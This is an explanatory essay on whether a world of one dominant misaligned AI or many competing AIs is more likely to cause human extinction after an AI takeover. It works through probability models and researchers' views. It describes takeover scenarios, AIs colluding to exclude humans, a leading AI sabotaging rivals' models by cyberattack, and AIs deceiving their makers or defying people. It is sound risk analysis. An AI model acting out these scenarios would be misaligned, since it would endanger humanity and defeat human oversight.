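
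Sorting futures by how they end can make a world of many AIs look safer than it is. In the example, extinction follows in 17 of the 80 futures that still have several AIs, or 21%. But people who set out to build such a world would face a 25% risk of extinction, because some of their attempts would end in a war with one winner.

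## A worked estimate

In notes for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt estimates probabilities for most of the steps between an AI takeover and human extinction, and puts the overall chance that a takeover leads to extinction at about 25%. His estimate covers takeovers by one AI and by several, so it can't show which is deadlier. But a simple model with similar steps can show which guesses imply that many competing AIs are safer than one dominant AI, and which imply the reverse.

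### Greenblatt's tally

Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that AIs in power would have slight concern for humans, either because they cared or because they expected someone else to reward them. He gives a 20% chance that slight concern wouldn't be enough, because the AIs might be impatient, never get round to acting on it, or be racing one another. Multiplying 85% by the 80% chance that it would be enough gives 68%, which he rounds to 70%.

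He then allows for the 30% chance that the AIs care much more than slightly, which would probably overcome those obstacles. This lowers the chance of failure from 20% to 15% and raises the 68% to 72%. Some AIs might also not want to expand quickly, which raises the estimate slightly further.

After these adjustments, Greenblatt guesses that industry has a 25% chance of killing a high fraction of people, including a 15% chance of killing everyone. He doesn't explain the 15%, but it happens to equal the chance that the AIs have no concern for people. The figure would make sense if AIs with some concern, but not enough to prevent mass death, usually still spared some people.

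| Cause | Chance that everyone dies | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die in expectation |
| AIs that want to kill people, or to change them beyond recognition | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if industry doesn't kill everyone | About 25% of people die in expectation |

The chances of extinction add up to 24%, or about 25%. Treating the causes as independent would give about 22%, but the guesses are too rough for the difference to matter. The takeover contributes a fifth of the extinction risk, but its expected death toll is nearly as high as industry's.

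In the LessWrong discussion of the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt became less optimistic. He put the chance that AIs would care about human survival for their own reasons at about 35%. By caring, he meant accepting the loss of at least a ten-billionth of their resources, or a delay of roughly six months. He put the chance that trade would give them enough reason to keep humans alive at about 75%, if they took acausal trade seriously and nobody offered more for a different outcome.

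If these two chances were independent, at least one motive would be present 84% of the time, almost exactly Greenblatt's original figure. But he accepts that the two chances are correlated. If humans, on reflection, wouldn't bother to rescue other humans, that would be a bad sign about both AIs and distant trading partners. The combined chance is therefore between 75% and 84%, and lower if some AIs ignore acausal trade.

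Greenblatt also raised his estimate of the chance that industry would cause extinction, or something effectively like it, from 15% to 25%. If his other two figures stayed the same, the total would rise to about a third.

All these estimates assume that misaligned AIs have already taken over, and they average over takeovers that may differ greatly. Suppose that a third of takeovers leave several AIs in power, and that slight concern fails 10% of the time when there is only one. For the average to be 20%, slight concern would have to fail 40% of the time when there are several.

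### Separating one AI from many

One commenter on the notes doubted that anyone knows enough to put numbers on these risks. That is a reasonable objection to relying on the totals in the model below, which uses invented numbers and is only an illustration. But working through it can still show which disagreements matter.

$$\begin{aligned} \text{survival with one AI} &= m \times s \\ \text{survival with many AIs} &= M \times \big(c \times s + (1-c) \times d\big) \end{aligned}$$

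Here $m$ is the chance that any given AI has slight concern for humans, and $s$ is the chance that this concern is enough to prevent human extinction when no rival interferes. With many AIs, $M$ is the chance that at least one of them cares. If at least one does, $c$ is the chance that the AIs reach a binding agreement to spare humans, and $d$ is the chance that the caring AIs can defend humans without such an agreement.

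Every case below uses Greenblatt's adjusted figure of 0.85 for $s$. The high value of $m$ is also his. The low value, 0.1, comes from a thought experiment by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who apply it to AIs that share humanity's values, a stricter condition than slight concern. The values of $c$ and $d$ are guesses.

| Case | $m$ | $M$ | $c$ | $d$ | Survival with one AI | Survival with many AIs |
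|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern is common, agreement is uncertain | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 72% | 55% |
| Concern is common, agreement is likely | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 72% | 74% |
| Concern is rare, ten independent AIs | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 9% | 37% |
| Concern is rare, ten AIs that all turn out alike | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 9% | 6% |

If each AI is likely to care about human survival but many AIs may not agree with one another, one dominant AI is safer because nothing stops it from acting on its concern. Having many AIs raises the chance that at least one cares from 85% to 95%, but the chance that its concern prevents extinction is then only 57.5%. If agreement is more likely and defence is stronger, the two scenarios are almost equally safe, with many AIs slightly safer.

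If any given AI is unlikely to care about human survival, a single AI will probably let everyone die. With ten independent AIs, there is a 65% chance that at least one cares, which more than makes up for the difficulty of acting on that concern. If all ten share the same values, they are no more likely than a single AI to care, and they still have to deal with one another, so extinction is slightly more likely than with one AI.

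Real AIs would probably fall between fully independent and identical. The errors of the three leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested had a correlation of 0.56. If friendliness were equally correlated, the chance of survival with ten AIs would be about 20%, still more than twice the chance with one. In this model, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.9 to remove the advantage of having ten AIs.

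### Optimists and pessimists

People who expect most AIs to care at least slightly about humans therefore have more reason to prefer one AI, and people who expect few to care have more reason to prefer many. If nearly every AI cares, extra AIs add a lot of competition and very little concern for humans, whereas if hardly any do, extra AIs are the main hope of getting one that does.

The next table keeps $c$ at 0.5 and $d$ at 0.3 and varies only how common concern is. The last column assumes a one-in-three chance that all ten AIs share the same values, which would make $M$ 0.95 when $m$ is 0.85.

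| Chance that each AI cares | One AI | Ten independent AIs | Ten AIs, with a one-in-three chance that all are alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 37% | 27% |
| 30% | 26% | 56% | 43% |
| 50% | 43% | 57% | 48% |
| 70% | 60% | 57% | 52% |
| 85% | 72% | 57% | 55% |

The chance of survival with one AI rises steadily with the chance of concern. With many AIs, it can't rise above 57.5%, however many there are, because agreement or defence can still fail. One AI is safer than many once the chance of concern passes about 68% if the many are independent, or about 58% if they are as similar as the last column assumes.

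Someone who thought the chance of concern was equally likely to be 10% or 85% would be almost indifferent between one AI and many, because with the same similarity as before, the chance of survival would average 40% with one AI and 41% with many.

The chance of a binding agreement matters far more to optimists. If $m$ is 0.85, $M$ is 0.95 and $d$ is 0.3, an agreement has to be at least 84% likely for many AIs to be as safe as one. If $m$ is 0.1 and there are ten independent AIs, an agreement needs to be only about 15% likely, even if defence always fails.

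### A weakness in the pattern

The model's most serious flaw is probably that it uses the same chances of agreement and defence whether one AI in ten cares or nine do. If each of ten independent AIs has a 10% chance of caring, and at least one does care, there is a 59% chance that only one does. If each has an 85% chance, eight or nine usually care. A lone AI would find it much harder than a group of eight to defend people, and perhaps to get an agreement.

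Suppose that when few AIs care, the chance of agreement falls to 0.2 and the chance of successful defence to 0.1. Ten independent AIs then give a 16% chance of survival, compared with 9% for one. With a correlation of 0.56, many AIs are as safe as one. Optimists who expect eight or nine of the ten to care might reasonably use the higher chances of agreement and defence, which make many AIs slightly safer than one. These assumptions can therefore remove the advantage of one AI for optimists and nearly all of the advantage of many AIs for pessimists.

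The chance of agreement might not fall that far if the other AIs were patient, because even one friendly AI would then have enough to compensate them.

### What else the model leaves out

The value of $s$ is slightly too low for the case with a single AI, because Greenblatt's 15% chance of failure includes races between AIs, which can't happen if there is only one. If races accounted for a third of the failures, $s$ would be 0.9, and survival with one AI would rise from 72% to about 76%. An agreement that ended the race would have the same benefit, so the order of the cases wouldn't change.

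The model includes AIs that care about people but leaves out AIs that want to harm them. Suppose we borrow Greenblatt's 4% figure for extinction from such motives and use it as the chance that each AI wants everyone dead. With ten independent AIs, the chance that at least one wants this would be 34%, though the others might stop it.

Where agreement is likely, having many AIs is safer by only about two percentage points, so an extra 2.5% chance of a war that killed everyone would remove that advantage. But *Multipolar AI is Underrated* points out that trying to create one dominant AI could also cause a war, because rival powers might launch a catastrophic attack to stop a project they expected to take over the world.

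Survival in the model means only that some people live. Suppose that defence saves a tenth of the population, and that agreements and a kind single AI save everybody. In the case where agreement is likely, extinction is slightly less likely with many AIs than with one, but the expected share of people who survive would be slightly lower, at 66% compared with 72%.

The model also starts after AIs have taken over, so it leaves out any effect the number of AIs has on the chance of a takeover. Suppose that aiming for one dominant AI carried a 40% risk of takeover, aiming for many carried a 20% risk, and humans could go extinct only after a takeover. Even in the case that most favours one AI, where humans survive 72% of the time under one and 55% under many, the overall risk of extinction would be 11% when aiming for one and 9% when aiming for many.

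If the AIs still obeyed human owners, $m$ and $M$ would both be close to 1, because nearly all the owners would want to live. Many AIs could then be as safe as a single AI only if an agreement were almost certain, or if defence without an agreement worked about as well as a single AI's protection.

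## Where researchers disagree

In the worked estimate, AIs that care about people either reach an agreement with other AIs, defend people without one, or fail at both. Some researchers would reject that starting point because they expect one AI to win quickly or several to unite against people. Others think many AIs could coexist for a long time, but disagree about whether law could restrain them and whether a single power would do any better. Several researchers worry mainly about tyranny or a future with little of value in it, either of which could happen without human extinction.

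### Whether many AIs would act as one

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect people to die whether one AI dominates or many compete, so they think the number of AIs matters little. Soares doubts that a contest between AIs would last long, and Yudkowsky doesn't expect people to benefit if it did. In a 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, Yudkowsky imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals sharing the world with humanity. He thinks they would naturally cooperate with one another and leave people out. In his view, people couldn't join their deals because they can't reliably predict a superintelligence's behavior from its code. One commentator agreed with him but thought the claim alone wouldn't persuade anyone who doubted it.

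*A Common Sense Case for Mutually Misaligned AGIs Allying* argues that AIs that don't share people's goals would form an alliance, even though they probably don't share one another's goals either. It responds to a plan to play AIs off against each other, in the hope that their different goals would lead each to stop the rest from taking over.

*Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) points out that the American constitution works only because politicians' ability to collude is limited. Checks and balances among AIs would need a similar limit. But a group that is bad at cooperating can still do well. Cats, for example, can't negotiate with humans, yet humans feed them, pet them and often pay for their medical care. Cats get this care because many people like them, so the example is less comforting if AIs are indifferent to people.

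Some supporters of many AIs are counting on the same ability that worries Yudkowsky. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes work by Andrew Critch and others on programs that read each other's code and cooperate once each can verify how the other will respond. If everyone had a personal AI to negotiate for them, people could take part in binding agreements without understanding the code. That would answer Yudkowsky's objection if the personal AIs were loyal and about as capable as the AIs they dealt with. If they weren't loyal, reading code would make it easier for AIs to agree to leave people out.

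An alliance of AIs might reduce the risk that humans go extinct as a side effect of what AIs do. AIs that have stopped competing can wait without losing out to rivals, just as a single dominant AI can, so one or two members that cared slightly about people could be enough to save them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction anyway because they doubt that AIs would care about people in a way that benefits them. Their main disagreement with Ryan Greenblatt and Paul Christiano is about what AIs will value, and it would remain even if everyone agreed on how many AIs there will be.

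### Whether one AI would pull ahead

Beren Millidge, in an essay from January 2026, asks what would let the first advanced AI defeat all the others. A lead of a few months is worth little unless the leader improves very quickly. If capability doubles every $T$ months and the nearest rival follows the same path $L$ months later, the leader is ahead by a factor of

$$2^{L/T}$$

With a lead of six months, the advantage is as follows.

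| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |
| 1 week | about 67 million times |

Millidge slightly doubts the fastest scenarios for AI self-improvement. Training a new model commonly takes three to six months, so a leader with a six-month lead could train only one or two successors before its rival caught up. Building data centres and power plants takes months or years, however clever the AI is. Returns may also diminish, because each further improvement from training has so far required a much larger increase in computing power. But an AI might learn new skills without full retraining, or quickly rewrite the software around it.

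The leader would also have to turn its ability into power before anyone caught up. Winning elections takes years, and earning enough money to buy all the world's computing power would probably take more than a few months. Millidge thinks the fastest route is a cyberattack that deletes a rival's model or plants subtle errors in it. A world of many AIs is therefore more likely to last if AI companies can protect their computers well.

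If a world with many competing AIs does last, Millidge sees an advantage in developers being able to try again. Alignment researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed to align GPT-4 if they had never seen such a system. After a few years of trial and error with earlier models, developers had techniques that worked reasonably well. Yudkowsky and Soares think developers won't get a second chance with a superintelligence.

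Millidge compares misaligned AIs to criminals, whom a society can contain as long as most people cooperate and attacking isn't much easier than defending. The comparison suits theft and violence better than pollution, because friendly AIs would probably need a large majority of the world's power to shut down everyone else's factories. Containing polluters therefore requires most AIs to be well behaved.

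Even if many competing AIs started out with good values, they might not keep them. Besides competition, Millidge worries that AIs could gradually change their values as they learn from one another. Even random changes would probably move them away from human values, because there are far more ways to disagree with people than to agree with them. Developers could correct this in later models only if they still controlled which models replaced the earlier ones.

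### Whether the law would protect people

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that societies nearly always have more power than any individual in them, however intelligent. He therefore trusts the rule of law, free markets and the disapproval of peers to restrain new kinds of mind, and considers many AIs safer than one. His optimism is about societies that enforce property rights, whereas nobody enforces them in his model of competing colonists, whom he compared to a wildfire.

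The usual objection is that AIs would have no reason to respect the rights of people who could no longer defend them. A commenter on the forum LessWrong replied that AIs would want to protect their own property, and robbing humans would weaken the rules that protect it. Today's AIs will become obsolete too, and newer ones could rob them in turn. Societies don't seize the savings of everyone over 80, partly because younger people would wonder whether they were next. The commenter added that although people's weakness would make them easy to defeat, it would also leave AIs little reason to attack them.

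Simple arithmetic shows how much this depends on fear of setting a precedent. Suppose that humans own a share $h$ of the world's wealth and $N$ equal AIs own the rest. If the AIs divide the humans' share among themselves, each runs an added risk $r$ of losing everything later. Seizing the wealth is worthwhile for them if

$$\frac{1-r}{N} > \frac{1-h}{N}, \qquad \text{that is, if } r < h$$

If humans owned 1% of everything, an added risk of just over 1% would be enough to deter the AIs from taking it, and if humans owned 0.01%, the risk would only need to be just over 0.01%. People could therefore become very poor compared with AIs and still keep what they had, as long as the AIs expected some danger from taking it.

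But the AIs might expect none. They could agree on a law that protects AIs and excludes humans, just as human property law has never protected animals' property. Another commenter in the same discussion compared people's future position to that of flies. AIs would gain more by mining cities for raw materials than by hiring the inhabitants. Weaker peoples with valuable land have often done badly, even when the stronger side was politically divided or some of it was allied with them.

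Property rights also wouldn't keep the planet habitable. People could own houses, pensions and valuable shares while industry overheated the world. The law would have to limit heat and pollution too, and lawmakers would have to tighten the limits as industry grew, against the interests of the richest firms. Critch, unlike Hanson, thinks the firms would outgrow or escape such laws, and in 2023 he put the chance of extinction from interactions among many AIs at about 50%. Hanson's view gives people better reason to expect that AIs won't rob them than that the air will stay clean.

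### Whether only a single power could stop the race

Nick Bostrom's case for a singleton is partly about evolution. In his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*, he worries that the minds best at multiplying may have little in their lives that anyone would value. For example, digital minds might hand over more and more of their thinking to standard modules because these work better, until they no longer had worthwhile experiences.

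Preventing efficient but empty minds from arising would be very difficult. Technology could eliminate random copying errors, but minds also change as they learn and grow, and some people alive today would happily give up their leisure to make more copies of themselves. Bostrom prefers to change which minds do well, for instance by taxing the empty ones and subsidising the others.

He doubts that a free market would protect worthwhile lives without this help. Empty but powerful minds might rob the others or take unclaimed space. The original population's values might drift over the generations. And if a million people wanted worthwhile lives to continue into the far future, each might leave the others to pay for it.

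A country that introduced such taxes alone would fall behind its rivals, and it might abandon the policy early because it could foresee this. A singleton has no rivals, so it could keep its taxes indefinitely. Bostrom also considers a war that leaves a permanent alliance in charge, with some of its members still living worthwhile lives. That alliance would also be a singleton, so he thinks it would be better to create one without the war.

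Bostrom's argument also applies to clean air, because a country that limits its industry to protect the air falls behind too. But he measures harm by the loss of valuable kinds of life, which needn't be human. A singleton that filled the galaxy with joyful digital minds would solve the problem he describes even if no humans were left. He also says that harmful competition may not be the default, and that a singleton could make an oppressive government global and permanent.

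In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi considers futures that almost nobody would choose but that competition brings about anyway, as it did with the spread of agriculture. According to Assadi, a world government could in principle prevent this, but so could strong coordination between several powers or a strong advantage for defenders.

Bostrom counts a stable alliance of leading powers as a singleton, so strong coordination is largely compatible with his view. A strong advantage for defenders is a real alternative to a singleton, because a country that nobody could conquer could spend its wealth on worthwhile lives even if it grew slowly. But strong defences would also protect polluters, so preventing them from causing extinction as a side effect would still require a common authority or an agreement.

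Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection can operate on AIs because companies adapt them to different jobs, then copy the ones that succeed and drop the rest. An AI told not to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the less scrupulous one will generally do better. AIs may also redesign themselves far faster than humans have children. The first developers' intentions could soon stop mattering, and selfish AIs would outcompete altruistic ones.

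The race Critch describes could kill people even if no AI's character changed, because the pressure comes from the system as a whole. Hendrycks expects competition to change the AIs as well. His argument depends on who chooses which AIs to copy. People bred wolves into tame dogs, and customers who want honest assistants could likewise make obedience an advantage. Selfishness is more likely to spread once AIs buy from other AIs and design their own successors. Hendrycks warns that people could lose control of their future, which might or might not mean extinction.

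### Objections to a single power

Hendrycks nonetheless thinks it would be dangerous for one country to seek control through AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a form of deterrence that resembles the nuclear kind. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a superpower would act before a rival could turn a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage, probably by threatening to sabotage the rival's project.

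Hendrycks and colleagues' summary of their case emphasises rogue actors who use AI to hack computers or design viruses, and war between great powers. They do not try to show that many AIs would keep Earth habitable. Deterrence might slow the race to build the strongest AI, since a state that got too far ahead would risk sabotage. But several powers would still be competing, so the selection pressure that Hendrycks describes could continue, and none of those powers would have to limit its factories.

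Critics of a US-led project add that its lead might be temporary. If rivals could catch up, the United States might need military force to stay ahead. The world would then risk a war over dominance without getting a stable single power.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* also argues that a single project could lock in one set of values, stagnate as large institutions often do, or fall under the control of whoever was most ruthless in the struggle to lead it. These are mostly reasons to expect a bad future in which humans survive, rather than extinction.

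Two of the objections to a single project concern extinction more directly. One organisation would probably test its AI less thoroughly than a whole field of companies and outside researchers, so the AI might deceive its makers more easily. And if all the most advanced technology were in one place, a single accident or attack could be catastrophic. A project without rivals would at least have more time for testing and could invite outsiders to help, though whether it did so would depend on who ran it.

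The post also cites the history of concentrated power, which includes totalitarian rule and genocide. This history is good evidence about how rulers treat people they don't need or trust, but weaker evidence about whether an AI would cause extinction as a side effect, because past tyrants needed the same air as their victims. The post concludes only that many AIs might be the lesser evil and that researchers have explored the possibility too little.

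### What the surveys and estimates measure

In August 2020, three researchers sent a survey to 135 people at leading AI safety and governance organisations, along with some independent researchers, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five scenarios and "other". In one scenario, a single hostile AI quickly became capable of dominating the world. In another, several AIs accidentally learned to seek influence and eventually took it from people. The other three were AIs that pursued easily measured goals instead of what people wanted, a war that AI made worse, and deliberate misuse of AI.

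The median estimates for the five scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, while half of the respondents gave the single hostile AI between about 5% and 20%. Median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. About 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the single hostile AI since they entered the field, though perhaps only because they came to think other catastrophes would happen first.

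The survey covered existential catastrophe, which includes futures where people survive but permanently lose their influence. Like Critch's estimates, the answers depend partly on how likely each kind of world is to arise, so they don't show which kind is deadlier. The respondents also answered before most of the AI systems now in use existed.

Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026) asked about the two worlds more directly in a more recent poll, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*. They asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum whether competition in multipolar worlds would destroy more than 90% of the value that would otherwise survive. This question isn't about extinction either. Humanity could keep Earth and lose the rest of the galaxy to AIs that did nothing worthwhile with it, and most people who answered yes would probably count that as a loss of more than 90%.

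Commenters on the poll disagreed in several of the same ways. One objected that bad outcomes were possible but not inevitable. Another thought that reasonable parties could use smart AIs to negotiate, so the important question was who would control the AIs. A third expected rival AIs to merge, and a fourth expected either a winner or more cooperation in the long run. A more pessimistic commenter cited mathematical models of AI races, in many of which developers neglect safety even when they would suffer much of the harm themselves.

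Another commenter agreed as strongly as the poll allowed, but mainly because many AIs seemed more likely to cause extreme suffering, which could be much worse than losing value. People's answers to such a poll may therefore depend on what they fear most. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* reports on later polls by the same organisation, which studies how to make AI compassionate. In one, respondents rated on a scale from −5 to +5 whether extra work on extreme suffering was more important than extra work on existential risk. Forum readers averaged −1.2, while a panel of 14 researchers, most of whom focus on suffering, averaged +1.2.

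A reply to Greenblatt's notes gives a 29% chance that AI will kill everyone or leave only a tiny fraction of people alive in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that it will kill between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it will kill fewer than 1%. These figures cover all futures, including those without a takeover. If there is a takeover, the reply's estimate is that about 89% of people will die, compared with Greenblatt's estimate of about 50%.

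The figures fit together if takeovers make up the first two groups and kill half of the people in the second:

$$\frac{29\% + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 8\%}{29\% + 8\%} \approx 89\%$$

On that reading, about 78% of takeovers would end in extinction or close to it. Greenblatt's original estimate for extinction was 25%, but he would count people kept in a zoo as survivors, so the gap between the two estimates is smaller than it looks.

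The reply's main argument is that an AI is unlikely to kill about half of humanity and stop. If people saw that industry was about to boil the oceans, they would fight, and the AI would either lose or exterminate them. Defences also tend to work until they suddenly collapse, as when a pandemic overwhelms hospitals or an army protecting civilians loses. Similarly, most airliner accidents kill nobody, but about half of those that kill anyone kill everyone on board.

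Unlike passengers in a plane crash, though, people are scattered across the world, so a war could easily kill a third of them without killing everyone. Overheating would be more like a crash, because nobody on the surface could escape it. If people would resist before then, as the reply argues, many of the deaths would be deliberate killings, and side-effect extinction would be rarer than the 29% suggests.

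The reply also argues that a rogue AI probably wouldn't calmly weigh a month's delay against the loss of some distant galaxies. When today's AIs defy people, they are often confused or playing a malicious character, and a more powerful AI might do something similar. This would weaken the case for one dominant AI, which depends on that AI being patient and consistent. Many AIs might be able to restrain an irrational one, unless it was strong enough to kill everyone first. The estimate doesn't separate takeovers by one AI from takeovers by several.

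### The main views compared

| View | More dangerous world | What the view depends on | Evidence that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critch | Many competing AIs | Rivals fail to agree on limits, even when their AIs obey them | AI-run firms or states accept expensive limits and keep to them |
| Greenblatt | Many, if they race | AIs care slightly about people and are patient enough to act on it | Capable AIs turn out to be impatient, or to have no such concern |
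| Yudkowsky and Soares | Little difference, since people die in both | AIs don't care about people in a way that helps them | Very capable AIs keep protecting people when they would gain by stopping and expect no punishment |
| Hanson | One dominant AI | Laws still protect people who have lost their economic importance | Governments relax pollution limits as AI firms grow richer |
| Bostrom | Many, if competition is harmful by default | Only a singleton can restrain competition | Rivals with no common authority limit their own growth for decades |
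| Hendrycks | Both are dangerous | Competition favours selfish AIs, and a bid for dominance provokes sabotage or war | Scrupulous AIs keep winning customers from ruthless ones, or rivals accept one country's lead |
| Millidge | Undecided, but many AIs allow more chances to correct mistakes | Leads stay short, and good AIs can contain bad ones | One AI pulls further ahead with each generation, or disables its rivals |
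| *Multipolar AI is Underrated* | One, tentatively | AIs that represent people can negotiate and enforce agreements for them | Those AIs collude against the people they represent |
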